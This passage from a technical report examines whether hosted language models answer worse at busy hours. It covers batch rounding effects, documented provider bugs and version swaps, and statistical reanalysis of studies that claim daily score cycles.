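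Newer methods are much faster. *CoRun* reads each prompt separately and then fills the batch with dummy entries so that it always has the same size. Qi and colleagues fix the layout only for requests that need reproducible output. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast code and stops the batch from influencing which version of that code the server uses. It takes 4% to 17% longer per token than standard software. The built-in reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving programs, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard modes. A provider could therefore now remove this link between load and text without slowing its service much.

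### Does a busier server get more answers wrong?

Whether a rounding error makes "have" or "know" more likely is unrelated to which word leads to the right answer, so the gains and losses in correct answers should roughly cancel over many questions.

The answers that change are mostly those to questions the model could get either right or wrong. For these questions, there is no obvious reason why the rounding errors of a busy server would produce fewer right answers than those of a quiet one. This applies even to a model that scores 94%, which has many more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

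Xin and colleagues tested this directly by giving two open models the 1,319 school-level mathematics problems in the GSM8K test at three levels of load, with standard software and greedy decoding. The server worked on eight problems at a time at the lightest load and 64 at the next. At the heaviest load, it received all 1,319 at once, which overloaded it.

| Model | Score, 8 at a time | Score, 64 at a time | Score, all at once | Texts that changed | Answers that changed |
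|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93.71% | 93.93% | 94.01% | 790 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.69% | 94.92% | 94.62% | 484 | 16 |

Qwen gave four more correct answers under the heaviest load than under the lightest, and Llama gave one fewer. Even if every changed answer had gone from right to wrong, Qwen's score would have fallen by only 2.5 points and Llama's by 1.2. If 33 answers change at random, the net effect on the score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.4 points, so a consistent loss of much more than one point would probably have been visible.

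GSM8K answers are short, and rounding errors have more chances to change the result when answers are longer. The random-sampling results of Yuan and colleagues include longer answers. The table below gives the average BF16 score at each batch size and the FP32 average over all batch sizes. The AIME'24 scores are from 64 attempts per problem. Qwen2.5 on MATH500 is missing because its published BF16 scores duplicate another model's.

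| Model | Test | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME'24 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME'24 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME'24 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
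| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 35.8 | 36.4 | 36.7 | 36.5 |

Batches of 32 scored higher than batches of 8 in six of the seven rows, by 0.3 points on average over all seven. This difference is probably chance, since batches of 32 scored 0.4 points lower on average in the AIME'24 results with 16 attempts per problem. If the effect were real, models would do slightly better at busy hours.

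FP32 removes nearly all rounding error, but it scored higher than the BF16 average in only four rows and lower in three, with a mean difference of about 0.02 points. This suggests that rounding errors don't generally make answers worse, so changing which errors occur is unlikely to lower scores.

*Exact on Paper* (2026) reports a similar result for several techniques that serving software uses to save time. The techniques changed which requests a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly, but in their default settings they did not change its overall accuracy.

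Rounding could still produce an apparent daily cycle on a small test. Suppose a provider's batches always hold about eight requests at night and 32 at noon, and an evaluator asks the same 30 questions every day with greedy decoding. Two or three of the questions might go wrong in the larger batches, which would lower the noon score every day. With a different set of questions, the noon score might be higher. In practice, the composition of batches changes from moment to moment, so the same questions would not go wrong every day. A test with 16 times as many questions would also typically make a chance difference of this kind a quarter as large.

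### What could make busy hours worse

Batching could consistently lower scores if large batches did more than change rounding errors. For example, serving software often uses different code for different batch sizes, and a bug in the code for large batches would make answers worse whenever the server was busy.

Mixture-of-experts models may have another weakness. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If the software sets a fixed limit on how many tokens each expert can process per batch, a popular expert can fill up, and the remaining tokens skip it. A request would then lose part of its computation because of what other users had sent. More tokens would skip experts during busy hours if the limit did not grow with the batch.

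Xin and colleagues' results are evidence against the software dropping tokens from full experts in one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's score did not fall under heavy load. In SGLang's reproducible mode, its text was the same at every load, which would be very unlikely if tokens had been dropped. But providers that write their own serving software may handle full experts differently.

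Number formats with even fewer digits, such as the 8-bit format FP8, could also cause a problem. To fit values into FP8, the software divides them by a scale. Xin and colleagues point out that some systems calculate one scale for the whole batch at run time. One request with unusually large values can then set the scale for all the others, and their smallest values may round to zero. A large batch is more likely to contain such a request, so precision could drop more at busy hours. Xin and colleagues ran their accuracy tests in BF16, so their results do not show whether this happens. Providers can avoid the problem by giving each token its own scale or by fixing the scales in advance.

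## Do providers change what they serve, and do they do it when busy?

Providers do change what they serve under a fixed model name. The documented changes came from new weights, faulty software or new default settings, and most lasted for days or weeks. There is no documented case of a provider lowering quality on purpose at busy hours. Anthropic and OpenAI deny doing so, and outsiders can only partly check their denials.

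Each kind of change would have a different effect on a series of test scores:

| What changes | Whose answers change | Shape in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | Everyone who uses the name | A step |
| New hardware or compiled code | Requests that reach the affected machines | A partial step, diluted by the unaffected requests |
| New default settings | Users who leave the settings alone | A step for them, nothing for others |
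| Lower quality on purpose at busy hours | Requests sent at those hours | A daily cycle |

### New weights under an old name

In May 2025, Google replaced the March version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, named gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, with a new version. In Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that the March name now pointed to the May version and that they did not need to do anything.

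Developers could see this swap because Google's API returns the name of the model that answered. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user requested the March version and received an answer labelled 05-06. The user had spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code. Google later redirected the May name too, according to an apparent staff reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*

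A change like this can raise scores on one test and lower them on another. Google promoted the May version as better at coding. When it released a third version in June, a forum user noted its excellent benchmark results but found it worse at summarising academic and legal texts.

OpenAI treats its chat app and its API differently. On 6 August 2026, it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and kept the name. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the version in its Work and Codex products did not change, so one name now covered two versions. When OpenAI cut the price of o3 in its API in June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager there, wrote that the weights were the same and that a changed API model would get a new name. He gave one exception, chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that OpenAI intended to point to different models over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

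OpenAI had taken the same position two years earlier, when many users thought GPT-4 was getting worse. Willison (2023) quotes the company's statement that models in the API "are static" and points out that this statement did not cover ChatGPT.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of the question, appeared a few weeks later. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

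Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, objected that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, though neither can recognise a prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March snapshot usually answered "prime" and the June snapshot usually answered "not prime". They concluded that the model's habit had changed, not its ability. The programming result had a similar weakness, because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted such code as unable to run.

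Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the scores became 84% in March and 51% in June. The drop shrank from 95 points to 33, so the choice of numbers explains most of the original drop. It does not explain all of it, because a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on the new test, and the March snapshot scored much higher.

The study also did not show a silent change, because OpenAI offered both snapshots under their own dated names. Only developers who used the undated name gpt-4 would have seen an abrupt change, when OpenAI moved that name to the June snapshot.

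### Faulty software on some of the machines

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a quality drop in a hosted model. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

The first bug appeared on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's routing software began sending some ordinary requests to servers set up for a coming feature, prompts of up to a million tokens. These requests got worse answers, for reasons the company did not explain. At first the bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way Anthropic spreads requests over its servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet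 4 requests went there.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to get the follow-up messages too. As a result, some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer. Replies to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors.

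The other bug affected the step in which the software picks the next token. Claude draws only from the most probable tokens, which the software finds by ranking tokens across many chips. Some parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it in August 2025 after rewriting the code in a way it believed fixed the cause. Removing the workaround exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

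Anthropic began to undo the two later changes on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, but the correction did not reach all of Bedrock until 18 September. Bedrock and Vertex AI customers were affected much less. At its peak, misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs did not affect either platform. The same test run through Anthropic and through Amazon could therefore have produced different results from the same weights.

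Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not lead to a wrong answer. The company's tests were too noisy, and it did not run them continuously on its live servers, which it has since promised to do. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

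The bug was probably even harder to detect because it affected only some requests. Suppose a misrouted answer was 10 percentage points less likely to be right (an invented figure, since Anthropic published none). Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower the average score by 0.08 points, and misrouting 16% would lower it by 1.6 points. If the model normally scores about 70%, an evaluator would need about 2.6 million answers from before the bug began, and as many from afterward, to reduce the sampling noise in the comparison to half the smaller drop. The larger drop would take about 6,600 answers from each period, but the misrouting rate was that high for only an hour.

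The bugs' effects may also have varied with the time of day by accident. The share of misrouted requests changed from hour to hour, since one hour was worse than the rest. If the load balancer sent a larger share of requests to the wrong servers when the right ones were full, misrouting would have followed a daily cycle. This is a guess, because Anthropic published no hourly figures, and the worst hour fell on a Sunday, which does not suggest a problem tied to office hours.

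The token-picking bug had a more direct link to load. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and batches tend to grow when a server is busy. Anthropic did not say which batch sizes triggered the bug, so the errors could have been more common at busy hours or at quiet ones.

Before this incident, Anthropic had ruled out drift. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who wrote that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software, and that the company saw nowhere "where drift could happen". Sixteen months later, the problem was in the software around the model file, not in the file itself.

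OpenAI found smaller faults of this kind in the autumn of 2025, after users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's week-long investigation, which found no single large cause. The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which it then removed. It also found a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence.

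The team trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention, a measure of whether people kept using Codex, to the time of day, the hardware, the software version and other details. The results gave some support to the finding about older hardware, and Tibo does not mention any effect of time of day. This omission is weak evidence against a daily cycle, because the published account does not list a result for each factor and people stop working for many reasons besides poor answers.

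At least one problem was on the users' own computers. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces it to a version of the Codex program that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025. The investigation missed it. johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, with a way to reproduce the problem, and OpenAI then fixed it.

### The same weights from different hosts

Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis tested one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, running it 32 times through each of about a dozen hosts. Several hosts scored 93.3%, while Groq scored 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80%.

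Azure's score was low because its servers ran an old version of the vLLM serving software that ignored the requested reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis had requested high effort, but Azure ran every request at medium. Microsoft updated the software, and the update would have appeared in a series of scores as a step upwards.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the outputs of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with those of the original weights, and a statistical test found a difference at 11 of them. A difference in outputs doesn't necessarily mean a lower score, because a host may have changed only the style or the rounding.

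A fixed gap in scores between hosts can cause drift for customers of services that forward each request to one of several hosts, depending on price and availability. Suppose one host scores 93.3% and another 80%, and the weaker host receives 10% of the requests at night and 40% at noon. The average score would be about four points lower at noon, even though neither host had changed. An evaluator can prevent this by naming the host in the request, if the service allows it.

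### New defaults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. The company told users about the change and reminded them that they could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

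The second change concerned memory. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning as a record of why it took each step. On 26 March, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session quicker to resume. A bug made the program delete it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

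This bug could easily have looked like a daily cycle. A user who left a session open over lunch would have found Claude more forgetful in the afternoon, no matter how busy Anthropic's servers were.

The third change was an instruction to write less. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the hidden text that comes before the user's messages. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

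None of this affected the API, so an evaluator who called it directly and set the effort level would have measured no change. One who tested the same model through Claude Code with default settings might have seen scores drop on 4 March, recover on 7 April, and dip again from 16 to 20 April. The memory bug would have appeared only in tests that left a session idle for more than an hour.

Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed when it lowered the default effort setting, because the model was thinking for too long. It did not mention busy servers as a reason, and the setting was the same at every hour. In the same report, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, so it evidently does not count lowering a default that users can change as degradation.

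### What providers say about busy hours

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, who acknowledged capacity and reliability problems during much of July and August 2025. Lowering model quality could have saved computing power, but the company wrote in its postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

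Eight days earlier, Anthropic had written in *Model output quality* (2025), a page of updates on the incident, that it never "intentionally" degrades quality because of demand or other factors. The later statement omits "intentionally", so it is a stronger promise about load. The earlier wording would still be true if a bug got worse under load, as the batch-size bug may have.

OpenAI employees have similarly said in public discussions that the company does not switch to quantized models when load is high or change the behaviour of its API models by time of day, apart from the small rounding effects of batching. They also say that replies can be slower under heavy load, and that ChatGPT and Codex change more often than the API, for example when the company adjusts a prompt or the default thinking time.

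Google does not appear to have made a comparable statement. Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (2026) reports a wave of complaints in August 2026 that Gemini had become slow, forgetful and bad at following instructions. Some users believed Google was saving computing power, and a few said they had seen an effort value in the model's reasoning output fall from 1.0 to 0.5. Nobody had confirmed this independently, and Google had not responded when the article appeared. The complaints it describes were not tied to particular hours. If Google had halved the effort for everyone, scores would have dropped and stayed lower, rather than rising and falling each day.

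A provider that runs out of capacity can also refuse requests or buy more machines. H_Express, a developer on Google's forum, reported that Google had paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro because of high demand. Fortune (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic promised its users more capacity in the months after the Claude Code complaints. Neither measure makes answers worse, but refusals at busy hours will lower the score if an evaluator's software counts them as wrong answers.

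### Lowering precision under load is feasible

*MorphServe* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes what it serves when busy, as sceptics suspect providers do. The system addresses a common trade-off between answer quality and memory. A model with full-precision weights gives the best answers but takes up a lot of memory, and when the memory is full, new requests have to wait. A quantized model takes up less memory but gives slightly worse answers all day, even when there is memory to spare.

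MorphServe switches between the original and 4-bit versions of a model's layers while the service is running. A language model has a few dozen layers, which process the text one after another. Before the service starts, the system measures how much each layer's output changes when its weights have fewer digits, to rank the layers by sensitivity. It then monitors memory use and waiting times during operation. When these pass a limit set by the operator, such as a wait of more than 100 milliseconds, it replaces the least sensitive layers with 4-bit versions, which can free up to three quarters of the memory those layers used. It puts the originals back when memory use and waiting times fall.

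The system can replace a layer in a model with 7 billion parameters in about 6 milliseconds, and it can do this while the model is answering. An answer may therefore switch from the full model to a partly quantized one partway through.

Su and colleagues tested MorphServe on four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, using summarization and reading comprehension tasks and 72-second extracts from real demand records. Quality was 0.51% to 3.82% lower with MorphServe than with the full-precision model, and 2.34% to 9.47% lower with a model that was quantized all the time. In exchange, MorphServe handled up to 1.83 times as many requests as the full-precision model and greatly shortened the longest waits.

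If a provider used such a system only at busy hours, and a test score of 70% fell by the same proportion, the noon score would be 0.4 to 2.7 points below the night score. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured quality by how closely the output matched a reference text, not by counting correct answers. The extracts also mixed calm and busy moments, so quality probably fell further at the peaks than on average. A provider could limit the loss by setting a stricter threshold, as the researchers did in a cautious mode that reduced quality by 0.11% to 2.18%.

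The experiment shows that a provider could create a daily cycle in quality, with a loss of quality small enough for many users to overlook and a clear financial benefit. It is not evidence that any provider does this. MorphServe ran on one or two research machines with small models, and Su and colleagues present it as a new idea, not a description of commercial practice.

### What outsiders can check

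In an online discussion, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, Ted Sanders argued that if OpenAI were degrading its models, it would be "pretty easy to catch us with evals against our API". That is true of a large drop that affects everyone. With 2,000 answers per run, a four-point fall every afternoon would be visible within days. Measuring a half-point fall as well as the drops in the misrouting example would take about 67,000 answers in the afternoon and as many at night.

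Partial faults are much harder to catch. Anthropic's engineers had access to the servers, the code and a list of every recent change, yet they needed weeks to find bugs that affected a sixth of the requests to one model during one hour. An outsider who tests a few hundred questions a day would have had little chance of finding them.

Outsiders can record the model name in each response where the provider returns it, measure response times, and run the same test on another platform that offers the same snapshot, but they cannot inspect the weights or the serving stack. Even if scores clearly dropped in the afternoon, they could not identify the cause from the drop alone. It could come from a deliberate switch to lower precision, a bug that appears only in large batches, or a router that uses a weaker host when the better ones are full.

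## Do hosted models' scores follow a daily cycle?

No study has convincingly shown that a hosted model's scores follow a daily cycle. The only study to report a daily and weekly rhythm examined GPT-4o's answers to a single physics question, and its figures suggest that nearly all of the variation was sampling noise. A larger test of seven systems found almost no link between the hour and the share of correct answers. A cycle of a point or two can't be ruled out, because hardly anyone has collected enough answers at different hours to detect one.

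### One physics question, every three hours

Tschisgale and Wulff took their question from the German Physics Olympiad. It lists four statements about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs in different circuits, and only the last is correct. The model could select any number of statements and earned a quarter point for each one it judged correctly. In pilot tests, GPT-4o got the question neither almost always right nor almost always wrong, which left room for a small change in quality to affect its score.

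From 5 August to 31 October 2025, a program sent the question to the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 ten times every three hours, with the same prompts and a temperature of 1. A technical fault stopped it for about a day. At the other 693 time points, it collected 6,930 answers, with an average score of 0.632 out of 1. The scores showed no significant trend over the three months, and the weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean.

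Scores were generally lower from 21:00 to 03:00 German time and higher from 06:00 to 18:00. Monday had the lowest average, Sunday was about as low, and scores were higher from Wednesday to Saturday. Scores were highest on Wednesday at 09:00 and lowest on Tuesday at 03:00.

Chance could easily produce such contrasts. Each of the eight hourly averages comes from about 870 answers and has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the best and worst hours would typically differ by about 2.5 points even if the hour had no effect. Each of the 56 combinations of day and hour has only about 124 answers, so the best and worst combinations would typically differ by more than 10 points by chance alone.

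### The search for repeating waves

Tschisgale and Wulff therefore looked for rhythms with a Fourier analysis, which treats a series of measurements as a sum of regular waves and calculates each wave's power, which grows with the square of its height. They cut the series into overlapping segments of about 22 days, analysed each segment and averaged the results to get the power at 87 frequencies, from one cycle in 22 days to almost four cycles a day.

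To judge which frequencies reflected real cycles, they shuffled the scores into random order 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. Shuffling destroys any rhythm but keeps the same scores. They counted a frequency as significant if its power in the original series was higher than in 95% of the shuffled ones.

Six frequencies passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. According to the paper, they explain 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. The sum of the six waves has a range of 14 percentage points, but it reaches its extremes only when several waves line up.

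The analysis found no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff argue that this fits a daily rhythm whose strength changes over the week. If *t* is the time in days, multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one gives

cos(2π*t*) × cos(2π*t*/7) = ½ cos(2π × 6*t*/7) + ½ cos(2π × 8*t*/7)

The right-hand side has two waves, with periods of 28 and 21 hours, and no 24-hour wave. Engineers call these two waves sidebands. The researchers interpret their peaks at 30.9 and 21.0 hours as these sidebands, and the peaks at 7.3 and 5.5 days as a single weekly component that the method could not separate cleanly.

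### How much of this could be sampling noise?

The scatter in the paper's ten-answer averages is about what sampling noise alone would cause. The paper does not include this comparison, but its published figures allow it. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260. If the expected score never changed, averages of ten answers would have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.0822. The actual figure was 0.0829.

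Noise alone would produce a variance of 0.00676, and the measured variance was 0.00687, so noise can account for about 98% of the scatter. The remainder corresponds to real changes in the expected score with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. However, with 693 averages, the variance is uncertain by about 5%, so the standard deviation of the real changes could be anywhere from zero to about three points.

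The claimed periodic variation is larger than that. If it were real and made up 20.3% of the variance, it would have a standard deviation of 0.037. Combined with the sampling noise, it would have given the averages a standard deviation of about 0.089, but the measured value is 0.0829, more than two standard errors lower.

Chance is a simpler explanation for the six significant peaks. Each of the 87 frequencies had a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, so about four should have passed even in a series with no rhythm. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass about a quarter of the time. They are not quite independent because the method blurs neighbouring frequencies together, which makes pairs of false peaks, such as those at 7.3 and 5.5 days, more likely.

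The peaks are also about as high as one would expect from noise. With segments of 175 measurements and the weighting that Tschisgale and Wulff used, pure noise gives each frequency an average power of 2 × 1.5/175 of the total variance, or about 0.000118. Power varies from one frequency to another, and the highest of 87 is typically about 2.3 times the average. The table compares the six reported peaks with the six highest that noise would typically produce. The noise figures are approximate, and all powers are in millionths.

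| Reported period | Reported power | Typical power from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 21.0 hours | 271 | 270 |
| 7.3 days | 251 | 240 |
| 9.6 hours | 229 | 225 |
| 30.9 hours | 224 | 215 |
| 5.5 days | 210 | 205 |
| 8.6 hours | 207 | 200 |
| Total | 1,392 | about 1,355 |

Dividing the noise total by the variance of the averages, as the paper does with its own total, gives 20%. A model whose expected score never changed would therefore also seem to have periodic components that explain a fifth of the variance, because the method picks out the highest peaks and adds them up.

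The missing peak is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o's expected score on this question had no regular daily cycle of four points or more between the best and worst hours. A plain 24-hour wave of four points would have added about 200 millionths to the power at 24 hours, usually enough to pass the significance test. The analysis does not prove that the expected score was constant, because it could not reliably detect a two-point cycle and could have missed a pattern that changed from day to day.

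Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. Tschisgale and Wulff have published their data and analysis code, so others can test the individual answers for differences between hours.

### Does the pattern fit busy servers?

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that scores fell when demand was high. They reason that North Americans dominate ChatGPT use and that at least one coast of the continent is asleep between about 04:00 and 15:00 German time. Both coasts are asleep between about 07:00 and 12:00, and the best average score came at 09:00. The researchers call this reasoning speculative and note that a dated GPT-4o snapshot may run on its own machines, in which case demand for OpenAI's other models would not affect it.

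Other parts of the pattern fit the explanation less well. Scores were still relatively high at 18:00 in Germany, when it is noon in New York and 09:00 in California. Sunday fits even less well. Chat use in the BurstGPT records was lower at weekends, so Sunday should have been one of the best days, but it was almost as bad as Monday.

The missing 24-hour peak is also a problem for the load explanation. Multiplying the daily and weekly waves removes the 24-hour wave only if the daily pattern reverses during the week, so that afternoons are worse than nights on some days and better on others. If demand peaked every working afternoon and was just weaker at weekends, the pattern would not reverse. Demand would behave more like (1 + cos(2π*t*/7)) × cos(2π*t*), which keeps a 24-hour wave with four times the power of either sideband. Tschisgale and Wulff mention that time zone differences could weaken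 some peaks, but that alone would not weaken the 24-hour wave more than its sidebands.

Only some of the reported periods match the prediction. The 21.0-hour peak matches exactly, and 7.3 days is close to a week. The lower sideband should be at 28 hours, but the reported peak is at 30.9. A 28-hour wave would have shown up far more strongly at 27.6 and 29.2 hours, which the analysis also included.

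The paper attributes the 9.6-hour peak to the sidebands of a 12-hour wave and gives their periods as 10.6 and 9.2 hours. This seems to be an arithmetic error. The sidebands' frequencies are 2 ± 1/7 cycles per day, which correspond to periods of 12.9 and 11.2 hours, neither of which is close to 9.6. More complicated weekly patterns could produce waves at other multiples of one cycle per week, but these multiples are so close together that almost any peak would lie near one.

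Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge that they used one question and one model, took ten answers at a time, and did not compare GPT-4o with a model on a private machine. Even if the rhythm is real, using a single question is a serious limitation because the effect may not show up in the score for a whole test. If batch rounding were the cause, for example, the effect would largely cancel out across the test's questions.

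### A larger test of seven systems

The best evidence on time of day comes from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, in which Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their chat websites. They ran each of 1,458 test items, including school mathematics, general knowledge and questions about social bias, five times between March and May 2026. As a check on their main result, they examined whether the time of a request was related to the correctness of the answer.

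The check covered 50,173 answers from seven systems. For each system, the researchers first controlled for the question, since some questions are much harder than others. They then added a separate term for each hour of the day, which explained an additional 0.11% of the variation in correctness for GPT-5.3 Instant, 0.07% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.05% and 0.06% for two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.02% to 0.03% for three Claude models. A simpler version, in which correctness could only rise or fall steadily from midnight to midnight, explained at most 0.01%.

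Even these small increases may be due to chance, because adding 23 adjustable terms always improves the fit a little. If the answers in the check came through the API, chance alone would add roughly 0.03% to 0.07%, estimated from how often each system's repeated API answers agreed. The number of answers matches five runs through either the API or chat, but not both, and the paper does not specify which. Chat answers agreed less often, so chance would add more if the check used those.

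The figures allow for only a small effect on scores. If GPT-5.3 Instant scored about 85%, an increase of 0.11% would correspond to hourly averages with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, including chance variation. For the Claude models, the equivalent is about half a point. These estimates assume that the five runs of each question were well spread over the day. If all five took place at about the same hour, any effect of the hour would appear as a difference between questions.

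The weekday result, an increase of at most 0.04%, is less informative. Wang and colleagues finished many of the tests on a given system within two days, so they often could not compare weekday and weekend answers to the same question.

This study is less sensitive than the battery experiment in one respect. Two API runs of the same item were both right or both wrong in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the system. Most items were therefore so easy or so hard that a slight loss of quality would not have changed the result. But many ordinary benchmarks consist of similar questions, and evaluators should expect the time of day to have little effect on those.

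How the model was accessed made a much clearer difference than the time of day. API scores were 3.4 points higher on average than chat website scores, and the gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking on one test of everyday reasoning was 19 points. Someone who tests the API at noon and the website at midnight could easily mistake this gap for an effect of the time of day.

### Daily trackers and repeated tests

Public trackers repeat the same test to show whether models are getting better or worse. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives models about 100 short questions, such as naming a bird in a photograph or decoding a word. It runs at 02:00 US Eastern time, once a day for most models and less often for the most expensive ones. Because the hour never changes, the tracker cannot detect a daily cycle. If scores did fall in the afternoon, its results would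 be a little higher than the day's average.

In two weeks of results from August 2026, the scores changed enough from day to day to alter the models' ranking. The researchers concluded that models "may both progress and degrade" after release. They did not estimate how much change to expect from sampling noise. Each model gets one attempt at each question, so noise alone can give a score of 73% on 105 questions a standard deviation of up to 4.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which swapped places several times, averaged 73% and 72%.

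The two DeepSeek models' scores varied most, and their test was among the shortest. They cannot process images, so the tracker gave them only the 35 or so text questions. With so few questions, a score of 87% can have a standard deviation of almost 6 points.

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also count an answer as wrong if it takes more than five minutes. Kimi K2.6 exceeded the limit on 8% of its tasks. A tracker that applied this rule at different times of day might show a cycle in scores caused entirely by slower replies.

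Running a full test every hour costs much more than running it once a day. GardenBench costs about $50 per run. Another tracker, Daily-Bench, followed five model APIs but stopped after 40 days because of the cost, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper way to watch for changes. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. The researchers sent the letter "x" as a prompt, requested a single token, and recorded these probabilities. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour this way costs 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions.

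Chauvin and colleagues did this for more than four months at 189 endpoints, which are individual models offered by individual providers. The probabilities were never quite constant. GPT-4.1's probabilities fluctuated around their averages during two weeks in August 2025, as one would expect if other requests in the batch affect the rounding. To find lasting changes, they tested whether the averages had shifted. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, including nine at Fireworks' 14 endpoints.

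Hourly records like these could also show whether a provider switches to a cheaper copy of a model, such as a quantized one, at busy times. Quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, so the probabilities should shift when the switch happens and return when it ends. The method cannot measure the effect on test scores, because the first token after the letter "x" has little to do with whether a long answer is right. It also works only where the API returns probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did.

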